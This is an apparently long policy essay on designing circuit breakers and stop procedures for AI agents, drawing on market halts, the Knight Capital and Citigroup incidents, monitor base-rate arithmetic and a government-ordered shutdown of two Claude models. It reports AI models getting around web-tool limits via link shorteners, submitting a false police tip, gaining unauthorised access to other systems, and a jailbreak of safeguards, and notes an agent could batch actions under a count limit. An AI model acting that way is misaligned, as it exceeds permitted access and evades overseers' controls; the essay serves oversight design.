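*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a mathematical model of the problem. The model divides investors into optimists and pessimists about how well shares will do. Optimists borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts under control by selling a little at a time as prices fall. During a halt they cannot sell, so bad news could leave them owing more than they own. They therefore sell shares as prices approach the threshold for a halt, and the pessimists will only buy at a lower price. Prices then fall further and swing more sharply near the threshold, which makes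 a halt more likely.

According to MIT Sloan, the researchers compared the model with and without a circuit breaker to isolate the breaker's effect, and found that it generally lowered prices. The model shows that sensible traders could produce a magnet effect without panicking, but measuring its size requires real trading data.

Data from March 2020 suggest the opposite. WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group argued that prices had settled at levels with no particular connection to the 7% or 13% thresholds. On March 11, for example, the index fell no more than 6.07%. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee had recommended raising the first threshold to 10%, partly because of what happened in China. The only person who sat on both the subcommittee and the Working Group no longer saw a need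 for this after looking at the 2020 data.

I give more weight to WFE's finding than to the group's argument, because where prices settle is weak evidence of how traders behaved before they settled.

Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to trade beforehand. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, the only one that closes the market for the day, because the index has never reached it. A magnet effect may therefore be weak when the next halt is a short pause and strong when it is a long closure that the market is close to triggering. This explanation would fit both China and the United States, but it is based on only a few days of trading.

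### South Korea's busy year

South Korea has tested its triggers far more often. A fall of more than 8% in its main share index, the KOSPI, halts trading for 20 minutes. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) explains a milder step, the "sidecar". If KOSPI futures move by 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven program orders in that direction for five minutes, while other trading continues.

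*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the KOSPI had 49 sidecars by late September 2026, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. On November 6, the Korea Exchange used its full circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026).

The sidecar, the milder step, has often failed to prevent a full halt. On July 29 a sidecar came at about 10:55 a.m. and a full halt followed at 12:31 p.m., according to IANS's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). On November 6 the full halt came first, about three minutes after the market opened, and the sidecar followed at 9:34 a.m., shortly after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

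Critics told Lee that traders hurry to place orders before a sidecar begins, and that more orders pile up while it lasts. One market official said that frequent use had weakened the sidecar as a safeguard. The economist Shin Se-don replied that some correction was inevitable after such a steep rise in prices. A halt cannot undo bad news, so further falls do not by themselves prove that the trigger was wrong.

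The more basic problem Im identifies is that the signal does not distinguish a real disruption from a brief imbalance between buyers and sellers. On October 15 the smaller KOSDAQ market had a sidecar and then a full halt, and its index fell more than 7%. By the next afternoon it had regained 5.27%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). The price record does not show whether the halt calmed a panic or merely interrupted a volatile day.

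Hong Kong uses a gentler first step. When a major share's price moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes, but only within a set price range.

### What could play the part of price for an AI agent

Price is a convenient signal because it is a single number that everyone can see and that changes within seconds of trouble. AI agents have no equivalent. The operator has to combine several signals, each of which misses something. For the power company's switching agent, they might look like this:

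| Signal | Possible trigger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | The agent sends more than 120 instructions in an hour. | It misses a single disastrous instruction, and a storm can cause a harmless surge. |
| Spending | The agent uses up its daily budget for computing or purchases. | Opening the wrong switch costs almost nothing. |
| Permission use | The agent uses a tool that this kind of job has never needed. | It misses harm done with the usual tools, and new kinds of job look suspicious. |
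| Rule breach | The agent tries to operate a switch outside the approved job. | It covers only what the author of the rule foresaw. |
| Monitor's score | A second AI model rates the agent's behaviour as probably harmful. | The monitor can miss real harm and flag harmless work. |

A rule breach is the trigger most like a price band, because the control system can reject just the forbidden instruction. If the agent keeps trying, the control system can suspend it, much as trading in a share pauses after 15 seconds at the edge of its band. The rule is exact, so nobody has to estimate how likely the instruction is to be harmful.

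Counting actions is also exact, but the choice of what to count matters. If the limit applies to messages, an agent could stay below it by putting 20 switch operations into one message. This could happen without any intent to evade the limit, since an agent trained to finish jobs quickly might do better when it groups its instructions, or staff under pressure might set it up that way. The company should count switch operations instead of messages.

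A monitor's score can cover harm that no rule describes, but it is the least certain of these signals, and the scale of an AI deployment makes that uncertainty more serious.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a hospital group's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day, where a session is one agent working on one task, such as rebooking an appointment. One session in 100,000 is a true incident, in which the agent does something dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of true incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions.

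At that rate, the group has one true incident every ten days, or 0.1 a day. The monitor catches 0.099 of them a day on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999.9 harmless sessions, which is about ten a day. The proportion of alarms that are real is therefore:

0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 10) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 in 100

The monitor is accurate, but harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that it raises more false alarms than correct ones. People who hear "99% accurate" often overlook the base rate, which is the underlying frequency of incidents.

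Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching every incident, which would still leave only about 1 alarm in 100 real. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of harmless sessions, it would raise one false alarm a day, and about 1 alarm in 11 would be real. For an alarm to be more likely real than false, the monitor would have to flag fewer than about 1 harmless session in 100,000.

A second check can also reduce false alarms. Suppose it examines only the flagged sessions and confirms 99% of the true incidents and 1% of the false alarms. About one false alarm every ten days would then remain, and roughly half of the confirmed alarms would be real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two monitors built on the same AI model might well be wrong about the same sessions.

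### Matching the response to the evidence

If every alarm stopped all the hospital group's agents, they would stop about ten times a day, nearly always because of a false alarm. Staff would soon raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. But ignoring the alarms would mean ignoring almost every real incident.

False alarms are easier to manage if the first response is small. One alarm could suspend one session until a person has reviewed it. If each review takes 15 minutes, ten alarms a day take two and a half hours, which one member of staff could manage. With about 100 false alarms for each real one, the group would spend about 25 hours reviewing false alarms for every incident it caught. That is worthwhile if the incident could have harmed a patient. Stopping every agent might disrupt thousands of appointments, and a 1% chance of a real incident would rarely justify that.

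Several alarms close together are better evidence than one. If false alarms arrived independently and evenly around the clock, five or more would fall in the same hour only about once every 18 months. The group could reasonably respond to such a cluster by withdrawing a permission from all agents of the type involved. In practice, false alarms also cluster, because a software update or an unusually busy day can make many harmless sessions look strange at once. A person should check for such causes before extending the stop.

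The steps need to be far enough apart for the first to have some effect before the second begins, which China's were not. A severe signal should also be able to skip the early steps. If an agent tries to change a drug dose without authority, the software should cut off its access to prescriptions at once.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to require proof of harm before a stop. When a true alarm arrives, it looks much like the hundred false ones, so it would not meet that standard. The agent would continue to act while people gathered evidence, and the clearest evidence would often be the harm itself. Market rules do not require such proof. A price band blocks a trade at $47 even if nobody has shown that the order was a mistake, and a 7% fall halts the market even if the sellers are right. Traders can accept such weak evidence because the interruption is short.

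Legislators and others drafting a requirement could demand stronger evidence for larger and longer stops. A single alarm would be enough to suspend a session for 15 minutes. Keeping every agent switched off for a week would require a documented finding, and by then there would have been time to make one.

This depends on the first step being harmless, and in some systems it isn't. If an agent adjusts the oxygen supply to patients on ventilators, even a short suspension could be dangerous, and ten false alarms a day could do more damage than the rare real incident. For such a system, the first response to an alarm should be to block further changes, keep the last setting a clinician approved, and call a nurse to the bedside.

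## Working out how fast the stop must be

Even a well-chosen trigger lets some harm through, because the system keeps acting until the stop takes effect. Anyone drafting a requirement can estimate how much:

Harm = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + harm from actions already under way

The rate of harm is the damage per second or per minute while the fault lasts, measured in whatever unit matters to the operator, such as dollars lost or homes without power. Detection time runs from the first harmful action until a person or automatic control that can respond recognises the problem, so an unread alert does not count as detection. Decision time runs from then until a person or software orders the stop, and execution time runs from that order until the system takes its last harmful action. The stop time is the sum of these three times. The final term covers instructions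 that the system has already sent and that other systems will still carry out.

In a hypothetical from the SEC, a faulty algorithm sends $6 million of unwanted orders a second. Cutting the time taken to stop it from two minutes to 30 seconds would reduce the total from $720 million to $180 million.

The same arithmetic works backwards:

Longest acceptable stop time = (harm the operator can tolerate − harm from actions already under way) ÷ rate of harm

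If that firm could tolerate $60 million of unwanted orders, and none were already under way, it would have ten seconds to stop the system. Nobody can reliably notice a fault, decide what to do and act in ten seconds, so the firm would need an automatic stop. An operator that has an hour can leave the decision to a person.

Both formulas assume that harm builds up at a constant rate, but some faults cause harm faster the longer they continue. If the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, halving the stop time cuts the total harm to a quarter.

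### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2012. One of its main systems was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces that year's failure to Power Peg, router code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Power Peg stopped sending smaller orders when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one,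 where the flag would now start the old code. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

There was a warning before any harm occurred. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

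After the market opened, the old code processed 212 customer orders. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

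Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. If the positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit within the first second. At that rate, even an enforced cap of $500 million would have stopped the router in about three and a half minutes.

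Knight had no automatic control linking its orders to the firm's total capital. Its main risk monitor depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, and the figures lagged when trading was heavy. A price limit was in place, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

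Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders then activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

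Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

The failed repair makes a constant rate of loss unlikely. If the repair came after 30 minutes and multiplied the rate by eight by putting the old code on all eight servers, the first five minutes would have cost only about $15 million. An early stop would then have saved even more than a constant rate implies. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could close its unwanted positions, so any figure for a single minute is approximate.

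These figures exclude the effect on other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the incident while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC also faulted Knight's annual review of the controls.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had separate fields for the value of the sale and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

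Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader did check the total, but a price feed was unavailable and the software used −1 as the price. It therefore displayed a value of −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, all of which the trader dismissed without reading the full list. A second window gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

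The remaining orders then went to an algorithm that was meant to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day. The FCA's figures, which are rounded, give this breakdown:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them. | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets. | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun. | 242 | $163 billion |
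| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled the basket. | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The desk that normally watched for these was unstaffed because of planned leave, and the covering desk did not escalate them. Staff at the covering desk called other trading desks and searched news services to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

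The trader found the mistake after noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07, and cancelled the basket at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

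The stop time was 13 minutes and 50 seconds. Detection took about three-quarters of it, and the decision and the cancellation took the remaining three and a half minutes. If the covering desk had recognised the problem from the alerts in the first six seconds, and the other steps had taken just as long, Citigroup would have sold about $360 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion, assuming an even rate of selling.

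Knight lost nearly ten times as much as Citigroup because it took a little over three times as long to stop and lost money about three times as fast. Citigroup's algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, which left time to catch the error. When the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion sent to it.

An operator can slow an AI agent in the same way, by capping instructions per minute. The cap reduces the rate of harm from many faults, including unforeseen ones, but it may be unacceptable where the agent has to respond quickly.

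### Hard blocks and soft blocks

The hard blocks at Citigroup stopped $248 billion of orders from reaching the market before anyone knew there was a problem. Citigroup had already decided to stop such orders when it set the limits. A soft block lets the user decide whether to proceed, and in this case the user had made the mistake and believed the figures were right.

Both regulators criticised the warning window because it was easy to click through. A clearer window would have helped but might not have been enough. The trader also clicked "OK" on the second window, which displayed the correct total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

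Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London software blocked any single share order above $2 billion, but the 291 orders that went through were under that limit, averaging about $670 million, and the limit did not restrict their total. Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit for each order to $250 million. A mistaken sale of $3.9 billion could still pass the basket limit, so a hard block of this kind limits the size of an error but does not prevent errors altogether.

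Missing data also weakened the checks. London had a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, but that morning the system could not calculate the basket's total value, or "wave notional". It showed the warning "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", which the trader could dismiss like the others. When a safety check lacks the data it needs, it should block the action until a person has established the missing figure.

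Soft blocks are still useful where unusual actions are often correct. Suppose a hospital's software checks doses before a doctor prescribes them. Twice the usual dose may be right for a particular patient, so the software should show a warning that the doctor can override. A hundred times the usual dose is almost certainly a typing error, and the software should reject it. If too many warnings concern harmless cases, doctors will learn to dismiss them all.

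With an AI agent, the operator also has to decide who receives the warning. Soft blocks offer little protection if the agent can dismiss them itself, because the faulty reasoning behind an action may also lead the agent to confirm it. Each warning should go to a person who can see what the agent is about to do and has time to consider it. Even a hard block works only if the agent has no other route to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of its model Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-access tool.

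Anthropic has built a control for its own tests that resembles a hard block. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike Citigroup's $2 billion limit, this control relies on a classification that may be wrong.

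### A five-second limit and a 72-day delay

The five-second alert limit in RTS 6 covers only one part of the stop time. At Knight's average rate, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, and each further minute another $10.2 million. Citigroup's system produced its alerts about as quickly as RTS 6 requires, yet the selling continued for almost 14 minutes. A requirement for AI should therefore set a deadline for the whole stop, with the alert limit included in it.

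Some AI incidents have taken much longer to detect. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was making up and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the local broadcaster 6abc, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on October 7.

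On those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because the police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If it had reached investigators, they might have spent up to 81 days following a false lead. A requirement should therefore also set a deadline for telling the people affected, who may be able to limit the harm themselves.

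Judging this case by the five-second limit alone would be unfair, because a false tip is complete as soon as the agent sends it, and even a five-second alert would have come too late. Knight's losses, by contrast, mounted every minute. A hard block on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited "anything destructive" but "did not rule out form submissions". Even an instruction that did would have been weaker than a hard block, because it would have worked only if the model understood and followed it.

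Slow detection matters more when the same fault can recur. Suppose an agent completes 5,000 tasks a day and sends a false report in one of every 10,000. It would send one every two days on average, or 36 over 72 days. Each might look like an isolated mistake to the organisation that received it, so only the agent's operator could see the pattern.

Anthropic has reported an even longer delay. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, having missed it in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it had flagged. It found no other case of similar or worse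 severity. Searches like this can uncover old incidents, but far too late to stop them.

Five seconds is not the right limit for every AI agent, either. Software can compare an instruction with a fixed rule almost at once, while a second AI model may need longer to judge a whole session. If the agent acts once a minute, an alert that takes 30 seconds may arrive before its next action, but if it acts 20 times a second, an alert that takes five seconds arrives after another 100 actions. The limit could instead be set in actions, for example by requiring an alert before the agent has taken three more.

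### Stopping the power company's agent

The hypothetical power company can use the formula to set its deadline. Suppose a data update swaps the labels on some switches, and half of the agent's instructions now open the wrong switch. The agent sends one instruction a minute, and each wrong one cuts off 600 homes. The rate of harm is therefore 300 homes a minute on average.

An engineer notices after six minutes. The control room takes five more to decide to close the agent's account, and closing it takes one. At that point substations are still holding four instructions that they have not yet carried out, two of them wrong. The total is:

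300 × (6 + 5 + 1) + 2 × 600 = 4,800 homes

The company could reduce this number in several ways. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Change | Stop time | Homes cut off |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 minutes | 4,800 |
| An alert based on customers' electricity meters cuts detection to one minute. | 7 minutes | 3,300 |
| Engineers close the account first and look for the cause afterwards, which cuts the decision to one minute. | 3 minutes | 2,100 |
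| The control system deletes waiting instructions when the account closes. | 3 minutes | 900 |

The last change does not affect the stop time, but it prevents more than half of the remaining harm and gives the engineers more time to stop the agent. Suppose the company decides that no fault in the agent may cut off more than 1,500 homes. If the control system cannot delete the two wrong instructions, they will cut off 1,200 homes, and the engineers will have one minute to stop the agent before it exceeds the limit. If the control system can delete them, the engineers will have five minutes. A well-prepared control room might manage five minutes, but relying on people to meet a one-minute deadline every time would be unwise.

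A hard block could do better still by rejecting any instruction that would cut off homes outside the approved job. But if the control system uses the same mislabelled data to predict an instruction's effect, it will approve the wrong instructions too. The company could check the labels against a separate record before accepting an update. The meters are another independent source, but they can only report a loss of supply after it happens.

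The average rate can also hide a sudden jump in harm. Suppose each wrong instruction diverts more electricity onto the South line, and the sixth overloads it and cuts off the whole town. If substations carry out a wrong instruction every two minutes, starting at 10:00, the sixth takes effect at 10:10, so the company has less than ten minutes to stop the agent. If two more wrong instructions are always waiting and nobody can withdraw them, it has less than six, because when the fourth takes effect at 10:06, the fifth and sixth are already waiting. The company should base its deadline on the town-wide blackout, which is a much bigger problem than 600 homes losing power at each earlier step.

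For some hazards, no stop time is short enough. If the agent reconnects the North line while a crew is working on it, that single instruction endangers the crew immediately. The company needs a hard block on every switch that could make the line live, and the crew needs its own connection to the ground in case the block fails.

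## Deciding who may order the stop

A five-minute deadline leaves the power company's engineers no time to find out whether they are allowed to close the agent's account. The company has to decide beforehand who has stop authority, the right to order a stop. The person with that right might not be the one with technical control. Securities markets divide stop authority among several parties. In June 2026 the US government gave an order that only Anthropic could carry out, and far more stopped than the order specified.

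### How markets divide stop authority

Four parties can stop a trading algorithm's orders. Each has different information and different reasons to hesitate.

| Party | What it sees | How fast it can act | What it may lose by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own algorithms, orders and positions | At once, if a preset limit trips or someone decides | Profits, and protection from price changes if it stops halfway through a set of trades |
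| Broker | The orders of all its clients, but not the reasons for them | Before an order reaches the exchange | Fees, and perhaps the client |
| Exchange | Every order sent to it, but not what the same firm is doing elsewhere | Within seconds if software acts, longer if a member has to call | Trading fees and the goodwill of members |
| Regulator | Information from many firms and exchanges, often after the event | Usually last, because it must first hear of the problem | Public confidence, if the stop proves unnecessary |

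The trading firm knows its algorithm best but often has the most to lose by stopping it, so it may wait for more evidence. The exchange has less at stake but may not notice the problem, because thousands of unwanted orders at ordinary prices can look like normal trading.

The SEC's market access rule gives exclusive control of the risk checks to the broker, which sits between the client and the exchange, so that neither can loosen them. If a client could raise its limit whenever the broker's software blocked an order, the limit would be only a soft block.

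The rule has a narrow exception. The SEC lets a broker allocate certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that is closer to the final customer and better placed to carry them out. The first broker remains responsible for the result. Similarly, a hospital could let a software vendor run some of the checks on the hospital's agent while remaining responsible for them.

Control on paper may mean little in practice. FINRA found that some firms were not even sure what their own limits were.

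In RTS 6, the European Commission also requires a trading firm's compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, to have direct contact at all times with the people who can use the kill functionality, or to have access to it themselves. Compliance staff must also have a general understanding of how the algorithms work. These requirements give people who don't depend on an algorithm's profits a role in stopping it. But if compliance staff can only call the person with the switch, the firm still has to decide whether that person must do as they ask.

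### The order that switched off two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general release, with safeguards to keep customers from using its hacking abilities.

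Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the US Treasury Secretary on Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

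Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details.

The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

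Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

The government may have wanted a complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models altogether. If that is right, Lutnick ordered a complete shutdown without saying so; otherwise, the order did much more than he intended. A requirement that names the system to be stopped and the state it should end in would remove this ambiguity.

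Orders that named organisations worked better. Anthropic could look up a customer's name, but not the nationality of everyone using that customer's account. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly complied. When Lutnick began to relax the June order, he attached a list of approved organisations.

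### The dispute over the evidence

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that such a bypass was serious because it could let someone operate a cyberweapon.

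Anthropic had helped to make that argument by describing models of the Mythos class as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of the most advanced models.

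Anthropic later tested these claims and reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests do not fully answer the government's concern, because a bypass that works on an easy problem might also work on a hard one that only a Mythos-class model could solve. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary that strongly criticises the order, proposes taking real code with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, then testing whether the bypass lets Fable exploit it. This test would have provided much better evidence than a demonstration that many other models could match.

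The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the demonstration showed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. But the government may have had other information. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's AI testing centre handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

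The government and Anthropic also distrusted each other. They were already in a legal dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials were unhappy with Anthropic for expanding the list of organisations with access to Mythos. The National Security Agency had reportedly sought emergency controls even before Fable's release. Some observers therefore suspected that the order was a punishment, which Sacks denied. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence could have tested that suspicion.

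### An export law used as a shutdown law

Lutnick relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

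The department can impose such a requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

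The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never receives the model. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

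Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It points out that Lutnick restricted entire models without identifying any dangerous answers. The department could argue that competitors can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But under the same regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

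An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Its case may have merit, and the legal issue is also why the order is awkwardly designed. The department had authority over exports, so it wrote the stop in terms of foreign nationals. A law written for AI shutdowns could have let the department name a model, a group of customers or a kind of task.

### Eighteen days without Fable

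Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to an older one. But security teams that had started using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost it without warning. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check the nationality of their AI users.

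Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Lutnick had described how to apply for a licence but not what would make the models safe enough to return.

The order was first relaxed on June 26, two weeks after it was issued. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

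The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, ending a shutdown of about 18 days. Fable had been on sale for less than four days when the shutdown began. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. The order therefore led to changes, though a bypass that many less capable models could match was a weak reason to keep a product off the market for 18 days.

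*The Once and Future Fable* calls the phone request nonsense but argues that Anthropic should have withdrawn the model anyway and objected afterwards, because a future request might be justified. This is sound advice if a short stop does little damage. But a company that must obey any urgent call, even one that gives no reasons or time limit, has little protection from an official with a grudge. A law could make an oral order binding for 24 hours, after which it would lapse unless the official had given written reasons.

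### Who should move first in a critical system

An AI agent in a critical system may involve five parties. For the power company's agent, these are the company, the vendor that built the agent, the developer of the underlying model, the cloud provider whose computers run it, and the state.

The company should usually be the first to order the stop. Its engineers can see which homes have lost power and where crews are working, they know which switch positions are safe, and they can close the agent's account in a minute. But they may delay because the agent is useful or they hope to repair it, as Knight's staff did. Automatic limits and a written duty to stop the agent before trying to repair it would reduce that risk.

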